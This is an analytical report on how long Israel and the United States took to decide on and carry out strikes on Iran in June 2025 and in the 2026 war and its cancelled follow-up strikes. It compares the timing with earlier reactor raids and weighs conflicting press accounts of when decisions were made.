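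Begin and Olmert had worried that visible preparations would give their plans away. Netanyahu could let Iran see some of his preparations because the Iranians believed that Israel would not attack without American approval and participation, according to To Vima's *Inside ‘Operation Narnia,’ the Daring Attack Israel Feared It Couldn’t Pull Off*. Israel mainly had to hide the date and the agents it already had inside Iran. For months Mossad smuggled in parts for hundreds of explosive drones, and small teams took them to positions near air defences and missile launchers.

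### Waiting on Washington

Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet report in *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* that senior Israeli officials said privately they had decided by March to strike by June at the latest, with or without the United States. On 7 April Trump told Netanyahu at the White House that he was opening talks with Iran. Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported that month that Israel had been prepared to attack in May and that Trump had refused to support the attack.

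Netanyahu said only that various circumstances had prevented the attack in late April, and Ynetnews described the reasons as operational. Trump's refusal was probably the main cause, because several accounts agree on it and nearly all the Israeli plans at the time relied on American help. But the air force was not due to reach full readiness until that month, so some units may have needed the extra time.

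In mid-April Trump gave Iran 60 days to agree to a deal. The deadline expired on 12 June, and Israel attacked the next morning.

It is unclear whether Trump was still holding Israel back by then. Hours before the attack, he said he opposed it. Israeli officials told Axios that he was pretending and that they had a "clear U.S. green light", which the American side did not confirm. Mekhennet and colleagues found that the two governments had kept planning together during the talks and had encouraged reports of a rift. The Jerusalem Post reported that Trump approved but would have preferred more negotiation. He does seem to have stopped the attack in April, and by June he was at least no longer preventing it.

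Israel used the delay to prepare further. Pilots practised striking many homes at the same moment while intelligence officers tracked the people who lived in them. Israel National News reported that in the last two weeks before the strike, military intelligence developed a way to estimate each day how many senior figures Israel could kill at once, which helped set the exact time. Netanyahu chose the date about two weeks ahead, and he and his military advisers made the final decision on 9 June.

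The first aircraft struck at about 3 a.m. Israel time on 13 June. About 200 fighters hit more than 100 targets, and by 6:25 a.m. they had completed five waves of attacks, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*.

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the loss of Iran's last S-300s to the attack | 26 October 2024 to 13 June 2025 | 230 days |
| From the order to the attack | November 2024 to 13 June 2025 | 195 to 224 days |
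| From the order to the first planned date | November 2024 to late April 2025 | about 140 to 180 days |
| Postponement | late April to 13 June 2025 | about 44 to 54 days |
| From Trump's announcement of talks to the attack | 7 April to 13 June 2025 | 67 days |
| From the choice of date to the attack | about 30 May to 13 June 2025 | about 2 weeks |
| From the final decision to the attack | 9 to 13 June 2025 | 4 days |

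### Why the chance looked temporary

Israel had to strike the reactors at Osirak and al-Kibar before they started operating. It had no comparable deadline for Iran in 2025, but Israeli officials saw several advantages that they expected to lose at different times.

They thought Iran would have rebuilt its air defences by the second half of 2025. By June it had about 15 batteries along its western border, and in a single week Israeli intelligence found ten more that it hadn't known about. Iran's allies were also unusually weak. Hezbollah had agreed to a ceasefire in November 2024, which did not really hold until February or March, and Assad had lost power in Syria. An attack in June therefore carried much less risk of a second war in the north.

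Iran's missile production worried Netanyahu almost as much as its uranium. He said Iran was aiming to make 300 ballistic missiles a month, or about 10,000 in three years. The Jerusalem Post pointed out that this was hard to square with Israel's earlier claims. After the October raid, Israel said it had cut production from 14 missiles a week to one and that Iran would need a year or two to recover. The planned rate was about five times the rate before the raid. Although this was a plan rather than actual output, either the October damage had been smaller than Israel claimed or Iran was recovering much faster than expected.

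Axios reported that Iran also planned to open, within weeks, an underground enrichment plant that even the largest American bunker-busting bombs could not destroy. Barak had feared in 2012 that Iran would reach such a "zone of immunity."

Israel's own preparations added to the pressure, because the longer Mossad's drones sat in Iran, the more likely Iranian security was to find them. Officials said this risk influenced the timing. General Michael Kurilla, the American commander who had helped Israel plan the war, was also about to retire.

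The Jerusalem Post thought the real deadline was October 2025, when other governments would lose the power to restore international sanctions on Iran quickly. If so, the October 2024 raid gave Israel about a year in which to strike, and Israel took roughly two-thirds of that time.

### How close Iran was to a bomb

Four days after the attack, Israel sent the UN Security Council a letter from its foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar (Danon, 2025, *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*). Sa'ar called the threat imminent and the attack Israel's "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. He cited intelligence from recent months that Iran had accelerated its secret weaponization work, the research needed to turn enriched uranium into a bomb. Israeli military intelligence had warned the government about such work in January and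 May.

From 2023 the CIA also gathered evidence that Iranian scientists were exploring faster ways to build a bomb, in case the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, ever wanted one. It estimated that they could make a crude device in about six months, but could not test it first or put it on a ballistic missile. On 25 March 2025, 80 days before the attack, Gabbard (2025), the director of national intelligence, told senators in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI* that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not authorized one. She added that Iran had more enriched uranium than any state without nuclear weapons had ever had.

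Israeli officials privately agreed that Khamenei had given no such order. One called their difference with the Americans tactical rather than substantial. Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator, thought the real disagreement was between intelligence analysts and their political leaders, who found the same reports more alarming.

Israel's best argument for striking was that Khamenei might order a bomb without Israeli officials noticing in time. If they could have counted on noticing, they could have waited, since by June Israel needed only days to attack and Iran would have needed months to build even a crude bomb. But the Israelis had inside knowledge of Iran's programme, and sources had recently told The Jerusalem Post that Iran was still not very close to a point of no return. The newspaper called Israel's claim about that point "at least partially spin". Israeli intelligence could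 track Iranian scientists to their bedrooms, so it would probably have seen them start to assemble a weapon, though nobody could guarantee this.

Netanyahu conceded in interviews that Iran had been months or a year away from a weapon. He may have been less alarmed in private. The Libertarian Institute's *Discussions Before Iran War Indicate Nuclear Weapons Issue Was Less Pressing* quotes him as saying at a secret meeting the day before the attack that the danger would come "within a few years". The Institute is a partisan source and was relaying a Times of Israel report.

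Shih and colleagues concluded that the opportunity to hit a weakened Iran, more than any new intelligence, drove the decision to attack in June. An Israeli official told them that opportunity alone would not have been enough and that Israel acted out of necessity. Both could be true if fear of an Iranian bomb explains why Israel wanted to attack and Iran's weakness explains the date. Danny Citrinowicz, who once headed the Iran desk in military intelligence's research department, thought Israel should have given the talks a chance. He noted that after the attack Israel no longer knew where Iran's enriched uranium was.

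### What earlier years contributed

Israel had been working against Iran's suspected weapons programme since the mid-1990s, when its intelligence services first noticed what they took to be one. They built a network of agents in Iran, originally for sabotage and assassination. Without that network, Mossad could hardly have placed armed teams near Iranian air defences within a few months.

Pilots had to learn to fly more than 1,000 miles in groups of six to ten around a single tanker, taking turns to refuel. They also had to learn to time their missiles to land within 15 to 20 seconds of one another. Israel is only 290 miles long, so they trained abroad. In 2008 more than 100 fighters flew to Greece to test whether they could reach Iran's nuclear sites. Long-range raids on the Houthis in Yemen gave crews more practice in the year before the attack.

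Israel wasted some of its earlier effort. For years it put billions into a covert Mossad plan to destroy the nuclear programme. Insiders called the plan "completely unrealistic", and it left the air force short of money. Governments from Naftali Bennett's onwards moved the money to military options. Later Herzi Halevi, as chief of staff, persuaded Netanyahu to think in terms of a long campaign instead of a single raid. Israel had therefore developed the agents and flying skills it used in 2025 long before it planned that campaign.

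### Whether Israel could have been faster

Without the postponement, Israel would have attacked about five or six months after the order. The work on targets probably determined that timing, since the intelligence teams were still looking for a workable approach in February, after the air force had finished its plan. More staff might have helped, but the teams were stuck because they lacked an idea, and political pressure to hurry would not necessarily have produced one.

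Israel could have launched a smaller attack much sooner. In April 2024 it struck back within six days of Iran's barrage. When diplomatic constraints ruled out the intended flight path, planners worked out another overnight, with new refuelling points. In October the reply took 25 days and hit air defences, missile plants and one nuclear-related site. Both times Israel was retaliating, so its leaders had less to argue about than they would have before a preventive strike. Even so, the two raids suggest Israel could have bombed some nuclear sites in late 2024 within weeks of deciding to.

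An earlier, smaller raid would have done less damage. Israel could not yet keep aircraft over Iran, and Hezbollah could still have joined in. Most of the scientists and missile launchers would have survived, and so would Fordow unless the United States attacked it. Netanyahu's government chose to spend months preparing a larger attack because it thought Iran would stay weak until the summer.

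## The US decision to join the strikes on Iran, 13 to 22 June 2025

The United States bombed Fordow less than nine days after Israel attacked Iran. On the night of the Israeli attack, the American government had announced that it had no part in the operation. Trump appears to have decided much faster than Begin, who took more than seven months from his cabinet's vote to the raid on Osirak, or Olmert, who took six months from his first briefing on al-Kibar to the strike. But how long Trump took depends on when his deliberations began and which of his several orders counts as the decision.

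### Before Israel attacked

Trump spent the early months of his second term warning Netanyahu against a strike, according to The New York Times' *Shifting views and misdirection* (2025). The two governments planned for one anyway. Ynetnews' *Operation Narnia* reports that on an early visit to the White House, Netanyahu showed Trump four versions of an attack: Israel could act alone, lead with a little American help, share the campaign equally or let the United States lead.

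Liptak, Herb and Holmes (2025), in *How Trump quietly made the historic decision to strike Iran*, report that Trump's advisers drew up options months in advance for joining an Israeli campaign, and settled their differences over which ones to show him. At Camp David on 8 June, Ratcliffe told Trump that Israel was ready to strike, and his advisers presented the options, which included staying out.

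Netanyahu called the next day to say he intended to attack, and Trump asked for more time for diplomacy. On 12 June Netanyahu said the attack was imminent. Trump replied that the United States would not stand in the way but would not help with offensive operations, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima.

Trump may have been more supportive than that. Ynetnews' *Days before the Iran strike* cites an NBC report that a briefing from Caine had already led him to give tacit approval. He later claimed to have been "very much in charge" of Israel's first attack, according to RBC-Ukraine's *'I was in charge for that'*. But none of these accounts describes him committing American bombers before the war began.

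### Nine days in June

All times here are Washington times. The first explosions in Tehran came at about 8 p.m. on Thursday 12 June, according to the chronology in ABC Columbia's *11 days in June* (2025). By the next morning Trump was praising the attack to reporters who phoned him. Later that day he told an ally that "everyone" wanted him to get more involved, perhaps by dropping the GBU-57 on Fordow. On 14 June he told another adviser that he was leaning towards doing so, and the adviser came away convinced that Trump had already decided.

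On 15 June the United States secretly offered, through Qatari diplomats, to lift all its sanctions on Iran if Iran stopped supporting groups such as Hezbollah and replaced Fordow and its other working plants with facilities that could not enrich uranium. Iran rejected the offer without knowing it was the last before American bombers joined the war, according to Israel Hayom's *The deal that didn't happen* (2025).

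Trump flew to Canada that day for the G7 summit. From there he worked with the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, to try to arrange a meeting between American and Iranian officials in Istanbul. Axios' *It was a headfake* reports that Vice President JD Vance and Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, had started packing, and that Trump was prepared to go himself. By Monday afternoon the plan had collapsed. Khamenei was in hiding for fear of assassination, and nobody could reach him for his approval, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Israeli air strikes also made it dangerous for Iranian officials to leave the country.

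Israel's campaign therefore made it easier for the US to strike and harder for Iran to concede. A threatened government needs time to give in, and Iran had only a few days, for some of which its leader was out of contact. That may not have changed the outcome, since Iran was still able to reject the written offer, and its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said later that week that Iran would not negotiate over enrichment while under attack.

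While still at the summit in Canada, Trump ordered the Pentagon to begin final planning for a strike. Axios does not give the day, but he was there only on 15 and 16 June. Caine, Kurilla and a small group of officers had already begun refining plans the military had drawn up years before.

Trump was back at the White House before sunrise on Tuesday 17 June and met his national security team in the Situation Room. He asked about the plans, the risks and whether the bombs would work, and the military told him they were sure of success. According to the Wall Street Journal, he approved the attack plans late that day but held back the final order to see whether Iran would abandon its nuclear programme (Ward and Acharya, 2025, *Trump privately approved attack plans for Iran pending final order, WSJ reports*). The Journal's report, published on Wednesday, infuriated him.

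On Thursday 19 June Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, read out a statement in which he promised to decide whether to join the strikes "within the next two weeks". The New York Times calls this almost entirely a deception. Allison and Birnbaum, in *Donald Trump's strike on Iran*, quote a senior official who agreed that the statement was meant to catch the Iranians off guard but added that "there was also some truth to it".

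European officials met Araghchi in Geneva on Friday and made no progress. American officials concluded that Iran would talk to them only if Trump asked Netanyahu to stop bombing, which Trump was unwilling to do. At about 5 p.m. Trump ordered the military to begin the mission. He spent the evening at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey, where he was showing Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, around a reception for new members shortly before the bombers took off at midnight.

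Hegseth called on Saturday morning to check that the attack was still on, according to NBC News Clone's *How Trump decided to strike Iran*, an unofficial copy of an NBC story. In that account, he called again for final approval while Trump was in his helicopter on the way to the airport. Axios puts the final go-ahead slightly earlier, when Trump was still at the club and the bombers were about to go into full radio silence. Trump reached the White House at about 6 p.m., and the first bombs hit Fordow 40 minutes later.

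| Starting point | Date and time | Time to the first bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Camp David briefing | 8 June | about 13 days |
| Israel's attack | 12 June, about 8 p.m. | about 8 days 23 hours |
| Order for final planning | 15 or 16 June | 5 to 6 days |
| Approval of the attack plans | 17 June | about 4 days |
| "Two weeks" statement | 19 June, afternoon | just over 2 days |
| Launch order | 20 June, about 5 p.m. | about 25 hours 40 minutes |
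| Take-off | 21 June, midnight | about 18 hours 40 minutes |
| Last point of recall | 21 June, afternoon or about 6 p.m. | a few hours, or 40 minutes |

The bombers took off only seven hours after Trump gave the launch order, so the crews and aircraft must already have been nearly ready.

The last row has two values because officials disagreed about when it became too late to turn back. One told Axios that it was too late once the bombers went silent. Allison and Birnbaum report that Trump kept the right to abort until the aircraft reached Iranian airspace at roughly 6 p.m. A submarine had already fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan at about 5 p.m., according to Caine's briefing, published by Iran Watch. A recall at 6 p.m. might have prevented the bombing of Fordow but not the missile strike on Isfahan, unless the navy could have diverted the missiles.

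### When Trump decided

Officials and reporters have dated Trump's decision to almost every day of that week, on uneven evidence. *When Trump joined the war* (Freiberg 2025) relays the date of 18 June from a report on Israel's Channel 12 that named no sources. *Bluff and last-minute orders* (Kemp 2025) quotes a senior White House official who said that Hegseth received the final order on Saturday 21 June, when the bombers were already in the air.

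| Date | What happened by then | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Trump concluded that the talks were going nowhere | Vance, in NBC News Clone |
| Shortly after 15 June | Iran rejected the offer and Trump approved American involvement | a diplomat, in Ynetnews |
| 17 June | he had largely made up his mind | The New York Times |
| 18 June | he decided to strike | Freiberg |
| 19 June | he decided that intervention was necessary | Axios |
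| 20 June | he ordered the mission to begin | The New York Times |
| 21 June | he gave the final order | Kemp, To Vima |
| No single date | there was "not really a moment" | an official, in Allison and Birnbaum |

Most of these accounts can be true together because they give dates for different steps. Trump lost faith in the talks, began to favour an attack, approved a plan, launched the aircraft and confirmed the order. He could have called off the attack until the last few hours, so historians cannot single out an earlier step as the decision on the grounds that it was irreversible.

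The earlier dates look like decisions partly because Trump carried out the attack. If Iran had accepted his terms on the night of Friday 20 June and he had called the bombers back, people would now write that on Wednesday 18 June he had threatened to bomb Iran and the threat had worked, rather than that he had decided to bomb it.

Trump had ordered air strikes on Iran earlier, in June 2019, after it shot down an American drone, and then aborted them. According to Fortune (2019), he recalled that the planes would soon have reached "a point where you wouldn't turn back or couldn't turn back". When officers came for his final approval, he asked how many people would be killed. Treating the first order as the decision would therefore mean that Trump decided to bomb Iran in 2019. It was also unclear whether he had decided to attack in May 2026. He said he had been "an hour away" from ordering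 another attack, but American officials told Axios that he hadn't made a decision (*Trump held meeting on Iran war plans after pausing attack*, 2026).

For several days in June 2025, Trump probably intended to strike unless Iran gave up enrichment. He could hold that intention firmly on Tuesday 17 June while the outcome still depended on Iran. That would explain why an Israeli official told Axios that Trump had already decided by the time of the "two weeks" statement, while American officials said he would abort at any minute if he saw a diplomatic opening.

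The people giving these dates also had reasons to prefer some of them. An early decision makes the "two weeks" statement look like a clever trick, and Axios notes that Trump's aides work hard to project an image of total command. A late decision makes the diplomacy look sincere. Vance said only the president knew exactly when he had decided, and Hegseth would not name a specific moment.

The launch order is the most useful date for measuring the stages of a strike. By that measure, Trump made his decision about 7 days 21 hours after Israel's attack. He then had most of another day to change his mind while the bombers were in flight. Launching them before he gave the final order saved about a day. If he had kept them on the ground until he gave that order at, say, 4 p.m. on Saturday, and they had again needed 25 hours and 40 minutes, the first bombs would have fallen at 5:40 p.m. on Sunday.

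### Why it took days rather than months

The US had developed the bomb it would use, studied the target and done most of the planning before June. By the afternoon of 19 June, only three or four days after the order for final planning, the strike plan was largely in place and tankers and fighters had moved into position. Trump gave the launch order about a day later, so he does not seem to have kept a finished force waiting for long. He probably could not have launched this raid earlier in the week, though he might have managed a smaller or riskier one.

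Israel's attack helped even more. By midweek Israel had air superiority over Iran, according to Charlie Moore, a retired American general. He thought the United States could have carried out the raid without that help but clearly benefited from it. Channel 12 reported that the Americans gave Israel a list of air defences to destroy, and that the bombers made their attack runs only after Israel reported the route clear. Caine described much less cooperation. He said the Americans used the approach routes Israel had opened but otherwise just kept out of the airspace Israel was using.

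The Israeli campaign also meant that Trump only had to decide whether to join a war that seemed to be going well, rather than whether to start one. *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, argues that there may never have been a better time to strike. But Israel had spent more than six months preparing the campaign that created this opportunity. If the United States had needed to do that work itself, the time it took to decide and strike would have been much closer to Israel's.

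Few people took part in the decision. Allison and Birnbaum name about a dozen officials who knew of the operation beforehand, and the attorney general joined them only on Saturday. The Journal reported Trump's approval three days before the raid, so an official's claim to Axios that there were no leaks from the Pentagon or the White House is hard to believe. The group did keep the date secret, which mattered more than concealing the approval.

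Trump also did not need his advisers to agree. An article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife college describes the National Security Council, the formal body for such decisions, as hardly used in his second term. Kemp reports that the council met daily that week, so Trump was at least hearing advice, but he could overrule it. In March 2026 he said of his cabinet's disagreements, "I convince them all to, let's do it my way." After Bush's refusal, by contrast, Olmert had needed 54 days to bring his security cabinet to a vote.

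Congress did not vote on the strikes beforehand. Hegseth said the administration notified Congress once the aircraft were safely out of Iran. Leading Republicans had been in contact with Trump's team before the strikes, but leading Democrats learned of them only after the bombs had dropped.

### Who raised doubts, and what they changed

After Israel attacked, some senior officials privately urged caution. Vance wanted to "make sure all the tires were kicked" and to limit the danger to American troops. He supported a strike once he saw that Trump was close to ordering one. Channel 12 claimed that Vance had fully backed the attack and that reports of his reservations might have been part of the deception.

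Several of Trump's best-known supporters publicly opposed the strike, including the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and Steve Bannon, a former White House aide. Bannon had lunch with Trump on the day of the "two weeks" statement. Until then Trump was willing to hear warnings about oil prices, refugees, civil war in Iran and a long conflict. Officials said he was glad to listen to critics such as Bannon, but the critics did not sway him.

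By 17 June several opponents of a strike in Trump's circle had realised that they probably could not stop it, so they tried to keep it from becoming a war to overthrow the Iranian government. The raid was limited to nuclear sites, and Witkoff told Araghchi that it was a one-off. However, Trump had already said around 15 June that any American strike should destroy the nuclear sites and not aim to bring down the government, so the opponents may have reinforced that view but did not give it to him. They may also have helped to conceal the attack, since an adviser told Axios that the supporters urging restraint "gave him some space".

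Trump's own doubts may have taken up more time. According to Liptak and colleagues, he worried that the bombs might not destroy Fordow and that Iran's response might draw the United States into a long war. Officers could reassure him about the bombs, but nobody could tell him for certain how Iran would react, and that uncertainty seemed to make him hesitate.

The planners also worried that Trump would give the operation away. He had told everyone in Tehran to leave and had posted about controlling the skies over Iran, and one military official called him the "biggest threat to opsec" (operational security). To confuse anyone watching, the planners sent the decoy bombers west over the Pacific.

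Doubts about the intelligence had very little effect on the decision. On 20 June Trump told reporters that Gabbard had been "wrong" to say that Iran was not building a bomb. Two days later a journalist asked Hegseth what new intelligence had overturned her assessment, and he answered only that the president had looked at all of it. The CIA had delivered fresh assessments of Iran's nuclear progress, but it remained doubtful whether Iran had formally decided to build a weapon. Bush had refused to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 partly because the CIA had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme. Trump did not ask for that kind of proof, which removed a possible cause of delay and a possible reason to refuse.

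### Eight days or several presidencies

Hegseth said after the raid that "many presidents have dreamed of delivering the final blow" to Iran's nuclear programme. On that view, Trump finished a debate that had gone on for years. Earlier administrations had already worked out what to attack and with which weapon, so the remaining choice was when. Making that choice in eight days is much less impressive than deciding in eight days whether and how to bomb Iran.

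The earlier debates had all ended in a decision to wait, which weakens this argument. Allison and Birnbaum call the strike a turnabout, because a generation of American leaders, including Trump, had judged the risks differently. Earlier administrations leave a president their reasons for not striking as well as their plans. On 12 June Trump told Netanyahu that American forces would not help to attack Iran, and on 17 June he approved plans for them to do so. If he meant what he said on 12 June, he reversed his position in five days.

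Trump may not have meant it. A source told the Washington Post that during the months of joint planning, the thinking was "if talks fail, we are ready to go". If Trump had held that view since the spring, the days after 13 June mostly reflect how long he took to give up on the talks.

The decision took about 8 days counting from Israel's attack, or 12 counting from Camp David. Either figure is good evidence that one leader can decide on a preventive strike within two weeks when he already considers the threat intolerable, has a finished plan and has seen an ally attack first with little harm to itself. Israel's success probably mattered a great deal, because in April, when Trump had the same bomb and much the same plans, he chose to give Iran 60 days of talks.

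## War and cancelled strikes on Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the raid on Fordow. Netanyahu had presented his case for the war at the White House 17 days earlier. Trump had nearly ordered strikes in January, and by then American forces had been moving towards the Middle East for weeks. After a ceasefire in April, Trump prepared more attacks and called them off, one of them three hours before it was due to begin.

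The February war is an imperfect example of a preventive strike, because its aims went well beyond stopping Iran from gaining a dangerous capability. Trump wanted to kill Iran's leaders, and he told Iranians to take over their government. SOF News' *Operation Epic Fury Update* (2026) lists Hegseth's goals, which included destroying Iran's missiles and navy and keeping it from getting nuclear weapons. Trump also described the attack as payback for decades of conflict, starting with the hostage-taking of 1979, according to *Push from Saudis, Israel helped move Trump to attack Iran*, a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

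Trump claimed that Iran posed "imminent threats", but the IAEA had no evidence that Iran had resumed enriching uranium, and American military intelligence had estimated in 2025 that Iran would need a decade to build an intercontinental missile if it decided to. On that evidence, the war was not preemptive and was only partly preventive.

### January: too few ships

In early January Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters. On Tuesday 13 January Trump promised the protesters that help was on its way. By late the next morning his advisers expected him to order air strikes at any moment, according to *In Iran crisis, Trump confronted limits of U.S. military power*, another Washington Post report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The United States had alerted its allies, and ships and aircraft were moving. At about 3:30 p.m. aides at the Pentagon learned that they could go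 home as normal.

Trump's public reason for not striking was that Iran had cancelled the planned executions of 800 people. Military reasons mattered at least as much to the timing. He had sent a carrier group to the Caribbean for operations against Venezuela, and Pentagon officials worried that they had too little firepower in the Middle East to repel an Iranian counterattack. Netanyahu phoned Trump to ask him not to strike, because Israel relied on American forces to help shoot down Iranian missiles and was not fully prepared to defend itself.

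Officials expected Trump to have another opportunity to strike in two to three weeks, once more forces had arrived. The attack came 45 days after he held back, so waiting for those forces explains at most about half of the delay. The rest of the time went to diplomacy, deliberation and further reinforcement for a much larger operation than the one he had considered in January.

### What was under way before Netanyahu's presentation

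On 16 January the carrier Abraham Lincoln was in the South China Sea, more than a week's sailing from the Middle East. Caine said on 2 March that the armed forces had spent the previous 30 days repositioning to give Trump options, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (2026). The Standard's *'No aborts. Good luck'* lists hundreds of fighters, dozens of refuelling tankers and two carrier groups. Trump ordered the second carrier, the Gerald R. Ford, to the region only on 13 February, two days after hearing Netanyahu.

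American allies had also changed their advice. During the January crisis the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, urged Trump to hold back. Over the following month he publicly supported diplomacy but phoned Trump several times to argue privately for an attack. He warned American officials that Iran would come out stronger if they amassed such a large force and did not use it. A build-up meant to give a president options can therefore make the option of sending the forces home look worse.

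Trump's envoys, Witkoff and Jared Kushner, held three rounds of talks with Iran in February, which gave the United States more time to move forces. Several advisers later said that Trump had effectively made up his mind weeks before the attack, leaving only the date open. If they are right, Netanyahu's presentation may have settled a decision that was already close. The 17 days after the presentation are a poor estimate of how long the United States took to decide, and a worse one of how long it took to prepare.

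### A review completed overnight

*Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns*, a New York Times report carried in The Irish Times, gives the fullest account of the February meetings. Netanyahu spoke for about an hour in the Situation Room on 11 February, with the head of Mossad and Israeli officers on a screen behind him. He said bombing could destroy Iran's missile programme in a few weeks, and that Iran would then be too weak to block the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas passed. The Israelis also expected street protests to resume, and suggested that Iranian Kurdish fighters could invade from Iraq. Trump replied, "Sounds good to me."

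American analysts worked through the night to check these claims and reported the next day. They divided the Israeli case into four parts. They judged that American forces and intelligence could achieve two of them, killing Khamenei and crippling Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. They judged that the other two, a popular uprising and the installation of a secular government, were detached from reality. Ratcliffe called the Israeli ideas about regime change "farcical". Caine told Trump that the Israelis routinely oversold their plans because they needed American help.

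Working so fast doesn't seem to have harmed this part of the review. The officials who presented it already knew Iran's government and the American forces in detail, and their doubts about regime change have held up well. The Associated Press reported at the end of November that the war had failed to topple the Islamic Republic (ETV Bharat, *Netanyahu Backed Off From Striking Iran This Week*, 2026). The CIA's red teams also needed only days to assess the Syrian reactor in 2007.

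Setting out the risks of a war took longer. Over the following days Caine warned that a long campaign would drain American stocks of weapons, especially the interceptors that shoot down missiles, and said he saw no clear way to replace them quickly. He also warned that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz. Trump dismissed that danger because he assumed Iran would give in first. Iran effectively closed the strait and attacked American allies in the Gulf.

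Caine's warning was right and came about two weeks before the attack, so a longer review might not have helped. Secrecy probably did more harm than speed. The planning group left out Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, and the treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to deal with any disruption of the oil supply. Trump could have included them without delaying the attack, though each extra person would have made a leak more likely.

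Officials gave their accounts anonymously after the war had begun, when those who had been sceptical had an obvious reason to say so. They may have expressed their doubts more mildly at the time. Caine never told Trump directly that the war was a bad idea, and he listed so many considerations that some listeners thought he was arguing every side.

### Whether the review changed the plan

The review changed the argument for the war more than the war itself. On 12 February Trump said that regime change would be "their problem", without making clear whether he meant the Israelis or the Iranians. His decision on whether to go to war would not depend on regime change. He remained interested in killing Iran's leaders and dismantling its armed forces, the two aims his analysts thought achievable. The Irish Times does not report that the Americans dropped any target or moved any date because of the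 analysts' findings.

A person close to the administration said one reason Trump held back in January was that air strikes were not expected to bring down the Iranian government. A month later the analysts reached much the same conclusion, but Trump attacked anyway. By then he had far more forces in the region and a plan with other aims. But on the first day of the war he urged Iranians to take over their government, so he still hoped it would fall, though his advisers had ruled that out as an objective.

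Vance opposed the war most strongly. In January he had supported a limited strike to punish Iran for killing protesters, but he thought a war for regime change would be a disaster. At the last meeting he told Trump it was a bad idea but said he would support it if Trump wanted to go ahead. Rubio, now secretary of state, advised against a war for regime change but said the United States could destroy Iran's missile programme. Nobody at the meeting tried to stop Trump, so two weeks of disagreement among his advisers delayed him very little.

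### From the last meeting to the first missiles

In the last days of February, the Americans and Israelis learned that Khamenei would meet other senior officials above ground and in daylight. They might not get such a target again, and Netanyahu pressed Trump to move quickly. On 24 February Rubio indicated to congressional leaders that Israel would attack with or without the United States. According to a person familiar with the briefing, the only question left seemed to be whether American forces would join at the start or wait until Iran hit them.

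On 26 February Witkoff and Kushner told Trump that a deal with Iran would take months. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, announced a "breakthrough" the next day and expected more talks on 2 March, but the meeting above ground was due before then. Trump held his final Situation Room meeting at about 5 p.m. on 26 February. He said, "I think we need to do it," and Caine told him he had until 4 p.m. the next day to give the order.

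Trump gave the order aboard Air Force One at 3:38 p.m., 22 minutes before the deadline, according to the Washington Examiner's *How the Iran conflict was launched* (2026). The order ended with "No aborts. Good luck." According to the U.S. Army, the operation began at 1:15 a.m., mid-morning in Tehran. Khamenei died in its first hour.

| Starting point | Washington date and time | Time to the attack |
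|---|---|---|
| January strike held back | 14 January | 45 days |
| Netanyahu's presentation | 11 February | 17 days |
| Results of the American review | 12 February | 16 days |
| Final Situation Room meeting | 26 February, about 5 p.m. | about 32 hours |
| Final order | 27 February, 3:38 p.m. | 9 hours 37 minutes |

In June 2025, nearly 26 hours passed between Trump's launch order and the first bombs on Fordow, mostly because the B-2s had to fly from Missouri. In February 2026, the United States had ships and hundreds of fighters close to Iran, and it needed less than ten hours to go from order to attack. That made it possible to strike a meeting whose date the Americans had learned only days before. If the carriers had still been in the Caribbean and the South China Sea, Khamenei would have left the meeting long before they arrived.

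### Three hours from a strike

The nearby forces also left less time to call off an attack once Trump had ordered it. By 8 June American pressure, meant to protect nuclear talks, had stopped a large Israeli retaliatory attack on Iran while the jets were waiting, according to a Ynet report summarised in Israel National News' *The jets were waiting* (2026). Two days later American forces bombed Iranian surveillance, communications and air defence sites, and on 11 June Trump announced further strikes for that night.

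Trump then cancelled the strikes, saying that the "highest level of Iranian leadership" had approved a deal (The News International, *Trump shocks the world by cancelling Iran attack hours before strikes*, 2026). Two officials told NBC that American forces were three hours from attacking (Eichner, *US military was 3 hours from Iran strike*, 2026). The forces had received the order and prepared the munitions, and the cancellation surprised them more than Trump's threats had. An Israeli official doubted that Iran had officially approved anything. The United States and Iran did reach an agreement that month, but it quickly collapsed.

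By the end of June, Trump was discussing with Hegseth and Caine whether to abandon the talks and resume the full campaign, which some officials called "finishing the job". The Wall Street Journal reported that he decided to wait because a massive bombardment might wreck the negotiations. Israel National News' *Trump considered resuming Iran war but held off* (2026) adds that he was willing to let the talks run past their target date of 18 August. Meanwhile, he kept ordering small strikes when Iran broke the truce.

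About a month later Trump was threatening a much larger attack. On 1 August he announced that he had cancelled an American bombing campaign that Israel was due to join, according to World Israel News' *Trump calls off Iran strikes, citing 'imminent deal'* (2026). He later said Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Iran had asked him to stop. "We were all set to go," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump reveals US planned 'biggest attack since World War II' against Iran*.

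The evidence for the August attack is weaker than for the June one, because military officials confirmed that they had orders in June, while the main source for August is Trump himself. Scripps News' *Trump says US was poised for largest strike since World War II* (2026) reported that Tehran denied it was holding talks about the Strait of Hormuz. A State Department warning that fighting could resume at any time supports Trump's account, but it would also have made a bluff more convincing. Trump was using the threat of bombing to win concessions, so he may never have intended to carry out some of these attacks.

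### Ready forces and no order, October to December

Trump kept the decision open through the autumn. On 25 October he told reporters that there would be no strike that day, a statement that applied only to that day, as IBTimes UK's *'There Will Not Be a Strike'* notes. In early November American forces prepared for a possible order that never came, according to a Jerusalem Post report cited in UA.News' *Trump did not order strike on Iran*. Trump instead gave Vance and other officials several days to reach an agreement.

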